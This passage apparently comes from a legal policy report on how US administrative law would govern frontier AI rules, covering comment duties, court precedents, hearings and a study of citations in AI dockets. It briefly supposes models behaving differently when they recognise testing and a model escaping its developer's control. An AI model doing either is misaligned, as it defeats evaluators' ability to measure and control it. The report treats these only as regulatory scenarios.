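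The Second Circuit agreed that the evidence was inadmissible, but struck down the rule for ordinary smoked whitefish because the FDA had withheld its data and ignored vital comments. The product's history made the FDA's failure to respond harder to excuse. The eight cases of botulism reported from smoked whitefish between 1899 and 1964 all involved vacuum packs, which the industry had since abandoned. From 1964 through 1970, the industry processed more than 17 million pounds without a reported case.

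The judges accepted that an overwhelming public interest could justify a rule that put whitefish smokers out of business, but the FDA had to acknowledge that consequence and explain why the danger outweighed it. They did not decide that 180°F was the wrong temperature. The company raised this argument as a defence to enforcement and won seven years after the rule came out. An AI regulator that left a serious technical comment unanswered could likewise learn that its rule was unenforceable years later, when it first tried to penalise a developer.

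Under *Portland Cement*, an agency does not have to answer a comment that only identifies an error in a test. The commenter has to show why the error might have changed the result, as Striker did. The Second Circuit did not expect agencies to discuss every fact in every submission, and it thought one round of comments on the disclosed research would have been enough. It also exempted trade secrets and national security information from disclosure, an exception that could cover much of the evidence about frontier models.

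### Connecting the evidence to the choice

An agency can publish its data, answer its critics and still lose in court if its conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, most of which drivers could permanently detach. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit, and withdrew the requirement.

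The Supreme Court found this decision arbitrary. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, and NHTSA had not discussed it. The agency had also overlooked a difference between automatic and ordinary belts. Once someone reattaches an automatic belt it keeps working until someone detaches it again, so a driver's inertia favours using it. The opinion describes four faults that will normally make a rule arbitrary:

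- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem;
- its explanation contradicted the evidence it had;
- its explanation was too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

By contrast, the Court deferred to NHTSA on how to interpret the disputed studies. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual belts. NHTSA doubted that this result would hold for everyone, because the surveyed cars would not start unless the belt was fastened and their buyers were not typical drivers. A regulator deciding how far a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use would be making the same kind of judgment, and should get similar deference if it gives reasons.

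But NHTSA could not defend its decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty". An agency may act, or decline to act, on inconclusive evidence, but it must explain what the available evidence shows and usually why it is not waiting for more. All nine justices faulted the agency for ignoring airbags, but four thought its explanation about detachable belts was adequate.

### How much certainty courts require

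How much proof an agency needs depends largely on the wording of the statute. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. When the agency ordered cuts in the lead content of gasoline in 1973, manufacturers argued that it needed proof of actual harm. Such proof was very hard to get because people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, nobody had yet spent a lifetime breathing it at the levels then in the air, and researchers could find no unexposed population for comparison.

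In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four after a three-judge panel had set it aside. The majority held that "will endanger" allowed the EPA to act on a significant risk. Judges would not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect where a statute is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain because it is at the frontiers of scientific knowledge. The EPA could rely on many studies that were suggestive together even if none was decisive alone, but it could not act on hunches. The agency had helped its case by revising its analysis after the first comments and by publishing three successive reviews of the health evidence, the last of which discussed studies on both sides.

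OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, fared worse under a different statute. It had cut the limit for airborne benzene, a solvent known to cause cancer, from 10 parts per million to 1. A federal appeals court overturned the new limit. *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, a commentary on that ruling, reports that many people took it as a sign that judges meant to join the debate over the costs of regulation. In 1980 the Supreme Court agreed that the new limit was invalid. The lead opinion in the Benzene case required OSHA to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. OSHA had not tried to show this. It had assumed that a carcinogen has no safe level and set the lowest limit it considered feasible.

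The opinion did not require scientific certainty, and it let agencies make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. It gave only rough bounds for a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not count, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing gasoline vapour might. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) objects that the justices had almost no basis in the statute for demanding numbers, and that the demand could force agencies to choose between doing nothing and pretending to more certainty than they have. False certainty is a serious danger for frontier AI rules, because nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe. An agency could give a range and list its assumptions, which the Benzene opinion seems to permit.

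The FRONTIER Act would probably fall between these two precedents. It defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which suggests that officials could act before any harm occurs, as in *Ethyl*. But its licensing standard requires officials to compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk, and they could hardly do so without estimating the size of that risk.

The Supreme Court gave the strongest statement of deference to agencies' scientific predictions in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), less than three weeks before it decided *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. It knew this was uncertain, since water could enter a repository after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human interference. The Court upheld the assumption 8–0 because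 the Commission was making predictions at the frontiers of science, where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

They also considered that the zero for leakage was one entry in a table built for a limited purpose, and that the table erred on the side of caution elsewhere. For example, it assumed that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before workers sealed the repository. Another reason was that the Commission had published the uncertainties and explained why they should not affect an individual licence. Courts might defer similarly to a compute threshold if officials presented it as a way to choose which models to examine and disclosed what it would miss. Officials would have a weaker case if they presented it as a measurement of danger.

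### What changed in 2024 and 2025

In *Ohio v. EPA* (June 2024), the Supreme Court enforced the duty to respond strictly. The EPA had ordered industrial plants in 23 states to cut pollution that drifts into other states and forms ozone. It chose the required controls by estimating where further spending would stop being cost-effective across all 23 states. Other court orders then suspended the plan's legal basis in 12 of those states. Commenters had warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out, and the EPA had replied, in effect, that the plan could operate in whichever states remained. The Court voted five to four to halt the plan during the litigation because that reply probably did not explain why the same controls still made sense. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the comments had barely raised the point and that the EPA's method did not depend on the number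 of states.

The decision was preliminary, but it gives opponents of a rule a reason to comment on every assumption in an agency's model. It also gives officials a reason to explain what they would do if an assumption, such as an estimate of how many developers a threshold will cover, proved wrong.

A day later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, ending the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A judge would therefore owe no deference to an agency's view on whether the "training run" of a distilled model includes the computation spent on its larger teacher, since that is mainly a question about the statute's wording. Courts still review an agency's factual findings deferentially, including findings about how dangerous distilled models are. Congress can also give an agency discretion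 explicitly, and a phrase like the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels" may do so.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was more favorable to agencies. The federal board that regulates railways had approved an 88-mile line in Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. Opponents wanted the board to study the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled for the board and told judges to give substantial deference to an agency's decisions about how far and how deeply to study environmental effects. The case concerned the National Environmental Policy Act rather than a regulation, but an AI regulator could cite it when a commenter demands another study. It would help much less against an objection like the one in *Ohio*, where the agency had failed to answer a point about its reasoning.

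President Trump's May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" also requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific findings, subject to legal limits, and to report the uncertainties. Agencies should avoid relying on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. Like most executive orders, it gives outsiders no right to sue. But it would make a frontier AI rule harder to write, because outside researchers usually can't reproduce tests on an unreleased model and almost every catastrophe that such a rule is meant to prevent is unlikely. Officials would need to cite a statute that requires them to consider such catastrophes. The order also puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations, which critics fear could let political officials overrule scientists.

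### Two replies to an attack on 10²⁶

Suppose that Congress told an agency to set a compute threshold for models that could contribute materially to a catastrophe, taking account of how many models its staff could examine. The agency proposes 10²⁶ operations and publishes a list of 40 existing models with their estimated training computation. A university laboratory tests all 40 for dangerous cyberattack skills and asks for 10²⁵. A trade association runs a harder test on the same models, counting one as dangerous only if it completes a whole attack unaided, and asks for 10²⁷. These are their results, with invented figures:

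| Threshold | Models covered | University: dangerous models missed | University: harmless models covered | Association: dangerous models missed | Association: harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 25 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 10²⁶ | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 10²⁷ | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agency keeps its proposal and might explain itself like this:

> Some commenters preferred a higher threshold and others a lower one. The science is uncertain and still developing. After considering all the comments and drawing on our technical expertise, we conclude that 10²⁶ strikes an appropriate balance.

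A court would probably reject this reply. The university identified three dangerous models that the rule would miss, and the agency has not mentioned them, much as the FDA did not mention nitrite. The agency also cites uncertainty without describing the evidence, which *State Farm* forbids. A figure halfway between two requests is not reasonable just because both sides dislike it. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so any better reasons its lawyers offer later would not count.

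The same agency could defend the same threshold like this:

> We accept the university's finding that 10²⁶ would miss three dangerous models. The association found none missed because it counted only models that complete an attack unaided. The statute covers models that contribute materially to a catastrophe, so we give the university's measure more weight. By that measure, 10²⁷ would miss five dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would catch three more than our proposal but add eleven harmless ones, and our staff can examine about twelve models a year. Forty models are a small sample, and some may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested. We are acting now because developers expect to release more capable models before anyone could complete a larger study. We will repeat the comparison every year and propose a lower threshold if the rule begins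 to miss more dangerous models.

This reply would probably survive judicial review. It uses data that everyone could see, addresses each side's strongest point and ties the choice of test to the statute. Under *State Farm*, the agency may judge which test better suits the purpose, and it admits the weaknesses of its choice much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in *Baltimore Gas*. The university might still be right that 10²⁵ is safer. An agency with more staff could adopt that figure on the same evidence and probably win too, because the law allows a range of reasonable answers.

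The reply has weak points. If Congress had not told the agency to consider its staffing, the university could argue that officials relied on a factor Congress did not intend them to consider. And if the association had shown that the university's scoring contained an error large enough to change the table, the agency would have had to address that error too.

### Issuing a rule before taking comments

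An agency can issue a rule without first answering evidence from commenters if it has good cause. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, covers 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Major rules are broadly those with the largest economic effects. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116, often giving more than one reason. In 75 cases they argued that delay would be contrary to the public interest, in 53 that prior comment was impracticable and in 13 that it was unnecessary. GAO did not assess whether the claims were justified.

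Agencies invited comments afterwards on 115 of the 116 rules and received some on 109. They later issued final versions of 52, and in 49 of those they recorded how they had considered the comments. The other 64 rules had no later final version in which an agency could have replied. Many of these were probably temporary, since the sample includes 30 rules for pandemic loans to small businesses. Even so, a commenter who is told there will be a chance to correct a rule later may not get a reply.

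Use of these exceptions became more contentious in 2025. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) found that 182 of roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies, or about 30%, bypassed public comment in the first six months of Trump's second term. The study comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the administration. The 30% share is hard to interpret without a count for earlier years, and the law exempts many routine rules from comment. The share also covers rules of every size, so it is not comparable with GAO's figures.

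*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) provides better evidence of a change in policy. It describes how the White House directed agencies to repeal regulations that conflict with ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to treat comment on the repeals as "unnecessary". *Loper Bright* is on the list, although it concerns how judges read statutes and left earlier rulings in place. Few agencies had skipped comment on this ground by June 2026. More had used the ordinary good-cause exception to postpone compliance deadlines. In July 2025, for example, the EPA extended deadlines for controlling methane from oil and gas sites without prior comment. Environmental groups sued, but the agency issued a final version in December, and the court dismissed the challenge to the July rule as moot. The delay had been in force for four months without a ruling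 on whether the EPA had good cause.

Acting quickly is sometimes more important than gathering evidence through comments first. Under the Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Administrative Procedure Act, for example, regulators should not wait for comments when an accident investigation reveals a danger to air passengers. If testers found that a widely available model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, a 60-day comment period would be hard to defend. Early rules can also help the companies that must obey them. In 2021 several departments issued an interim rule on surprise medical bills partly because insurers and hospitals needed time to prepare before the law took effect. An agency can still correct its mistakes if it takes seriously the comments it receives after issuing a rule.

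A published rule is hard to change, which is a reason not to rush, and officials in a hurry may also do less analysis of their own. GAO found that only 18 of 55 interim rules issued in response to COVID-19 included information on economic effects, compared with 38 of 41 issued before the emergency. Courts have generally treated good cause as an emergency exception and read it narrowly, so a rushed rule may not survive a legal challenge. Relying on other exceptions carries the same risk. Section 553, which would govern the FRONTIER Act's regulations, also exempts rules involving military or foreign affairs functions, and officials might be tempted to classify frontier AI that way. In 2026 a federal district court rejected a broad use of the foreign affairs exception for an immigration rule, and the government has appealed.

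The argument for regulating frontier models before taking comments is strongest when the danger is specific and the order is temporary, such as a pause on releasing one model while investigators check an alarming result. It is much weaker for a lasting compute threshold or a required benchmark, because the researchers most able to find an error would see the data only after the rule had become law.

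## Can a public hearing settle a scientific dispute?

A hearing can require two laboratories that disagree to answer each other's questions, which they can avoid doing for months in a written docket. Past hearings on food, nuclear power and advertising sometimes uncovered facts that an agency or company had kept to itself, and a few narrowed the dispute. They rarely ended it, and the most elaborate took years.

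### Two kinds of hearing

| | Legislative-type hearing | Trial-type hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Usually anyone who signs up, if time allows | The parties and their sworn witnesses |
| Who may ask questions | The officials | The officials and the opposing parties |
| What the agency may rely on | The testimony, written comments and its own studies | Only the transcript, exhibits and papers filed in the case |
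| Time taken in one example | 2 days (nuclear fuel, 1973) | 20 weeks (peanut butter, 1965–66) |

At a trial-type hearing, whoever proposes the rule has the burden of proof. Parties have a right to cross-examine, but only as far as is needed to disclose the facts fully. An agency making a rule can take some or all of the evidence in writing if that does not harm a party's case.

The nuclear fuel hearing was a typical legislative-type hearing. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, held it to decide how much environmental harm from reprocessing fuel and storing waste to count when licensing a reactor. It released its staff's survey of the evidence in advance, and more than 40 people and organisations sent comments. For two days in February 1973, electric utilities, a reactor manufacturer, the EPA and a coalition of 79 groups and individuals made statements, and only the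 Commission could question them. The staff revised the survey afterwards, so the hearing improved the evidence a little. But opponents could not question the official who testified that the waste could be stored safely.

### Why most rules need no trial

A statute requires an agency to hold a trial-type hearing for a rule only if it says the agency must make the rule "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", or something equivalent. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court read that condition narrowly. Railroads were short of freight cars, and the Interstate Commerce Commission wanted to charge them for each day they kept another line's boxcar. The statute let the Commission act "after hearing". The Commission published its tentative charges, took written statements for 60 days and refused requests for an oral hearing.

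The Court held, by six votes to two, that the written statements were a sufficient hearing. It contrasted two older cases from Denver. In the first, a landowner charged for part of the cost of paving a street had a constitutional right to argue the case in person. In the second, officials had raised the valuation of all the taxable property in the city, and no owner had a right to a hearing. The boxcar charges resembled the second case because they applied to every railroad. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the charges amounted to setting a price and that the railroads deserved a fuller hearing.

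The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, observed in 1993 that agencies rarely used trial-type rulemaking except in some rate-setting proceedings.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the nuclear fuel rule, largely because it thought the two-day hearing had not aired the issues properly. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed 7–0. It held that an agency may offer extra procedures, but a court may not require more than the statute does except in extremely rare circumstances. The Court reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards that a different procedure would have been better, agencies would protect themselves by holding a full trial for every rule. It also doubted that more procedure would automatically produce a better record.

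An agency writing the FRONTIER Act's regulations could therefore refuse to let a university cross-examine a developer's scientists, or it could borrow a compromise from the nuclear fuel dispute. When the regulator reopened its hearing in 1977, it let participants suggest questions for the hearing board to ask the other side's witnesses. This gives a critic some chance to test a claim without letting lawyers take over the hearing, though environmental lawyers dismissed it as a repeat of the original procedure.

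### What cross-examination uncovered

The peanut butter hearing is the standard warning against trial-type rulemaking. In 1959 the FDA found that manufacturers were replacing peanuts with cheaper oils, and proposed requiring anything sold as peanut butter to be 95% peanuts. The FDA later lowered this to 90%, while the manufacturers' association wanted 87%. According to the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*, the hearing produced nearly 8,000 pages of transcript, and participants began to feel that they were arguing over pointless details. An appeals court upheld the 90% standard in 1970.

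Cross-examination tested some of the evidence. *When does it stop being peanut butter?* (Boyce, 2016) describes how Ruth Desmond, co-founder of a consumer group called the Federation of Homemakers, questioned witnesses without a lawyer. A lawyer for Procter & Gamble, the maker of Jif, had suggested separating the technical and consumer parts of the hearing, but the examiner let Desmond attend both. She asked one producer whether the years of delay would get shoppers used to fewer peanuts, which the examiner called a significant question. The manufacturers' lawyer also challenged Desmond's evidence. She had relied on the American Home Economics Association's 1959 support for 95% peanuts, and the lawyer produced a 1965 letter in which the association favoured 87%.

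The parties also submitted surveys of cookbooks, patents, factory recipes and shoppers. Their real disagreement was over how much peanut a product called "peanut butter" should contain, and none of the surveys could establish that. An FDA official conceded that a product with more oil was not necessarily bad. The hearing gathered new evidence about what consumers expected, but the sides remained three percentage points apart, so it mostly prolonged the dispute.

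The Atomic Energy Commission's hearings on emergency cooling, which opened in January 1972, accomplished much more. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the fuel overheats. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The Commission nevertheless issued interim standards in 1971 that relied heavily on computer calculations. At the hearings, opponents advised by the Union of Concerned Scientists used cross-examination and internal documents to show that some of the Commission's safety staff and scientists at its national laboratories doubted those calculations. Alvin Weinberg, who still ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, also told the Commission's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

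This was new evidence, and the Commission would probably not have volunteered it. The hearings produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and at the end of 1973 the Commission tightened the standards, lowering the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The hearings didn't settle the physics, and critics still thought the standards too weak while manufacturers thought them too strict. Later experiments, some of them in a small working reactor, showed that the required calculations generally overstated the danger, and in 1988 the regulator began to accept more realistic calculations.

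Much the same coalition of opponents took part in the two-day fuel hearing and learned far less there than at the cooling hearings. The comparison is imperfect, because the cooling hearings had dissenting experts for opponents to find, and the Commission complained that the party demanding cross-examination at the fuel hearing never said what it hoped to prove.

Congress tried a middle course in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975. When the FTC makes a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must offer an informal hearing and allow cross-examination where needed to resolve disputed issues of material fact. The FTC followed this process for its proposal to restrict television advertising to young children. After hearings in 1979, its staff concluded that the evidence showed children of six and under could not recognise an advertisement's bias. But the staff found no workable way to keep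 advertisements from those children without also keeping them from many older viewers, and the FTC dropped the proposal in 1981. The hearings had narrowed the scientific question considerably, but the science alone did not decide the outcome, because Congress had meanwhile restricted the FTC's power to issue such a rule.

Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor, calculated in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (2015) that the Commission's rules under the 1975 Act took more than five years on average, compared with less than one year for rules that Congress let it make through ordinary notice and comment. That gap overstates the delay caused by hearings, because Congress had often told the Commission what the faster rules should contain and when to finish them. The 1975 procedure can also be quick when few facts are in dispute. In 2024, the Commission completed a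 rule against fake reviews in under two years, after a short hearing. If the Commission turned its proposed policy on distorted AI outputs into a binding rule on deceptive practices, it would ordinarily have to follow the 1975 procedure, and deciding what counts as an accurate output could raise many factual disputes.

The prospect of a long hearing can also stop an agency from acting. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of some uses of antibiotics in livestock feed, but it never held hearings on the proposal. Heinzerling (2013) explains that the agency thought the law required trial-type hearings on each drug's safety, expected them to take too long, and instead encouraged the industry to cut back on the drugs voluntarily. A magistrate judge ordered the FDA to proceed with hearings, but the Second Circuit reversed that order in 2014.

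Most specialists in procedure have concluded that trials are a poor way to make general rules. ACUS's *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* (1971) reported a consensus among observers that the FDA's trial-type rulemaking had worked poorly. A year later ACUS advised Congress never to require trial-type procedures for questions of policy or broad fact, though it accepted them for issues of specific fact. Aaron Nielson, a law professor, disagrees in *Rethinking Formal Rulemaking*. According to a summary by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, he argues that cross-examination can help identify the information an important rule needs, and that the delay may be worthwhile.

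The cooling hearings support Nielson's view of cross-examination, but they also fit the distinction ACUS drew. Questioning could establish the specific fact of whether the Commission's own experts had doubts. Whether the pumps would work in a real accident was a much broader question that needed experiments. Similarly, cross-examination could establish how many tests a developer ran on a frontier model, which results it left out and whether its staff objected. It would be much less useful for deciding whether the model's behaviour in those tests predicts its behaviour in use.

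### Scientists as judges

Scientists might weigh scientific evidence better than lawyers do. The FDA tested this idea on aspartame, an artificial sweetener. It had approved aspartame in 1974 but suspended the approval after objectors argued that the sweetener might damage the brain and doubts arose about the manufacturer's research. The objectors gave up their right to a trial-type hearing in exchange for a public board of inquiry, in which three independent scientists heard the evidence and asked the questions.

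The board met in early 1980 and reported that autumn. It rejected the claim that aspartame was likely to cause brain damage, but could not rule out that the sweetener caused brain tumours in rats. It recommended against approval pending more studies. This narrowed the dispute from several possible harms to the interpretation of a few rat experiments. In July 1981 a new FDA commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, interpreted those experiments differently, cited a Japanese study that the board had not considered, and approved aspartame for use in dry foods.

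The law allowed the commissioner to reverse the board because its decision was preliminary and the commissioner had the final say. Opponents of aspartame have treated the reversal ever since as proof that politics overrode science. But unlike an ordinary agency file, the board's report let anyone see exactly where the commissioner departed from it and judge the reasons.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a more ambitious process, later known as the "science court", in *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967). Advocates for each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists. The judges would come from neighbouring fields, so they could follow the argument but would not already have taken a side. They would publish their findings on the facts and say nothing about policy, which they would leave to elected officials. In 1976,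 a presidential advisory group recommended an experiment to test the idea.

Nobody ran a science court in full. Minnesota's governor offered one in 1977 to settle a fight over the health effects of a high-voltage power line, but the plan collapsed because the farmers who opposed the line also wanted to argue about whether it was needed and why it had to cross their land. Their objection shows the main difficulty with the proposal, which is that whoever writes the court's questions decides which parts of a dispute count as science, and a party can lose much of its case at that stage. For frontier AI, a science court could reasonably consider how closely training computation tracks performance on a particular test of cyberattack skills, but it could not decide whether 10²⁶ is the right threshold without also deciding how many dangerous models the public should tolerate.

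Britain's inquiry into a proposed nuclear reprocessing plant at Windscale, in north-west England, ran into the same problem. A judge, Sir Roger Parker, heard evidence for 100 days in 1977. Objectors could call their own experts and cross-examine those of British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned company that wanted to build the plant. The objectors put a great deal of technical evidence on the public record. In his report, Parker sided with the company on almost every important point, and Parliament approved the plant in 1978.

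Brian Wynne, a sociologist who had helped local objectors to present their case, studied the inquiry in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982). He argued that Parker treated the dispute as a set of factual questions that an impartial judge could answer. Many objectors were more concerned about whether they could trust the nuclear industry and its regulators to keep their promises over several decades. In his view, the inquiry was partly a ritual that made a political decision look like the product of reason. Wynne was not a neutral observer, and an objector who loses has an obvious motive to blame the forum. But his account does explain why such a thorough hearing persuaded so few opponents.

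### Testimony in Congress

Most of the binding law on frontier models has come from legislatures, which hold hearings of their own. In Congress, a committee's majority chooses most witnesses and usually lets the minority invite at least one. Each witness typically speaks for five minutes, and members then take turns asking questions. Witnesses cannot question one another, and a member whose time runs out may never get an answer.

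*How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, is the largest study of who testifies at committee hearings. It covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. It shows that different types of witness supply different amounts of analytical information, meaning evidence and reasoning about a policy rather than anecdotes or expressions of support. It also finds that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and which ones they choose.

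A committee that wants more analysis can therefore get it by inviting different people, but the balance of opinion at its hearing is weak evidence of the balance among experts. If two of three witnesses think a compute threshold tracks danger well, that may only reflect who sent the invitations. The study measures how analytical testimony is, not whether it is correct.

A hearing can publicise a technical disagreement while doing little to narrow it, as a Senate hearing did in May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency to license AI models above some level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The scientist Gary Marcus called for independent researchers to review models. These proposals depend on different views of whether anyone can measure a model's dangers before people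 use it, but the witnesses did not have to test each other's views. They also left open what level of capability should require a licence.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency hearing

The July text of the U.S. House bill would create a hearing for one company at a time. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger left no time for that.

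Once served with a provisional order, the developer would have 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, would conduct the hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The order would stay in force until 45 days after service or seven days after the decision, whichever came first. So if the developer applied on day 10 and the Secretary decided on day 40, the Secretary would have five days to replace the provisional order with a final one. If the Secretary had not decided by day 45, the order would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

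The government would bear the burden of proof. The Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The developer would not have to prove that its model was safe, which would often be impossible. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", so the bar could be low. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for temporarily suspending a company from government business, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a hearing officer read the bill that way, one credible test result might be enough, even if the developer's scientists had serious objections to it.

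The bill does not mention sworn witnesses or cross-examination either, and after *Florida East Coast*, the word "hearing" does not guarantee them. But that case concerned a general rule. An order against a single developer is closer to the Denver landowner's paving charge, so the developer would have a stronger constitutional claim to argue its case in person. It could challenge the constitutionality of this part of the Act in court immediately. For any other objection, it would have to wait for a final order, which a court would review under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. During those first weeks, the hearing would be the developer's main chance to contest the evidence.

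There might be little scientific evidence at that point. A final order would require written findings and, if the Secretary had published methods for assessing such risks, a technical assessment that applied them. A provisional order could go ahead without the assessment, so the parties might argue about a danger that the government had not yet fully analysed. The duty to share information also covers only what the Secretary relied on, so it might not cover a memo from a government scientist who thought the test was flawed. That kind of evidence was the most valuable at the cooling hearings. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to disclose contrary assessments too.

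Thirty days is enough to settle some disputes. If the order rests on a report that a model escaped its developer's control, engineers from both sides can go through the logs and establish what happened. If it rests on a test showing that the model could help someone make a virus, the developer can ask whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. The two sides would find it much harder to establish in a month whether an amateur could carry out the model's instructions.

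Other scientists would have no right to take part. An independent verification organisation that found an imminent danger would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill gives it no role at the hearing. Committees of Congress would receive a copy of each provisional order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional orders. A university laboratory with evidence that the government's test was wrong might therefore not hear of the dispute until the hearing was over.

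## What evidence do commenters on AI rules supply, and what stays out of the record?

In comments to US agencies about AI, businesses cite fewer than half as many sources as universities, civil society groups and government bodies do in comments of the same length. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 2,664 comments. Companies build the systems and know the most about them, but they can describe what they have learned from running a product without citing anything, and they can keep their most important results out of the docket.

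### How the researchers counted citations

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington searched the *Federal Register* for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets include requests for information as well as proposed rules, and many have not led to a regulation.

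These dockets attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, and another 582 for reasons such as unreadable files or near-identical text from a mass comment campaign. To find citations in the rest, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They compared its output with 101 documents they had marked up by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those marked by hand. That is accurate enough to compare groups if the model errs about equally often for each.

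The final count was 26,540 citations. About 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

Simple averages would mislead here, because a long comment has more room for citations and some organisations file in many dockets. The researchers therefore used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how citations vary with the type of commenter when length stays the same. It also allows for the fact that some organisations cite heavily in everything they file, and that some dockets attract more citations than others. Its estimates amount to this formula:

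expected citations = 4.0 × multiplier for the type of commenter × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

The 4.0 is the estimate for a business comment of typical length. Doubling a comment's length raises its expected citations about 2.4 times.

| Type of commenter | Multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
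| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

The top four groups are too close together to rank with confidence, but all four clearly cite more than businesses do.

The groups also cite different kinds of sources. Universities cite research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses do. Businesses cite roughly one research article for every six websites. Trade groups cite about three times as many legal sources as businesses and twice as many government documents, but no more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies are writing informally and leaving the legal argument to their trade groups.

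### Preprints and self-citation

A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before peer review. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles, counting each paper's status on the day of the comment. The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade groups to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences between types of commenter were not statistically significant after the usual adjustments. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review. Many of the others are recent and may still pass.

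An agency that ignored preprints would miss much of the research on frontier models, and under a 180-day deadline it could not wait for journals to publish them. It can instead ask for the data and code, which would help officials assess a disputed result more than knowing the paper's publication status would.

More than half of the commenters in the self-citation analysis (55.8% of 779) cited their own organisation's work. Thirty-eight of them accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions. Some concentration is unsurprising, because an organisation that files long comments in many dockets has more chances to cite itself. But organisations of the same type differed widely even after the researchers adjusted for comment length and total citations. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves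 more than others did, as food companies had in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference.

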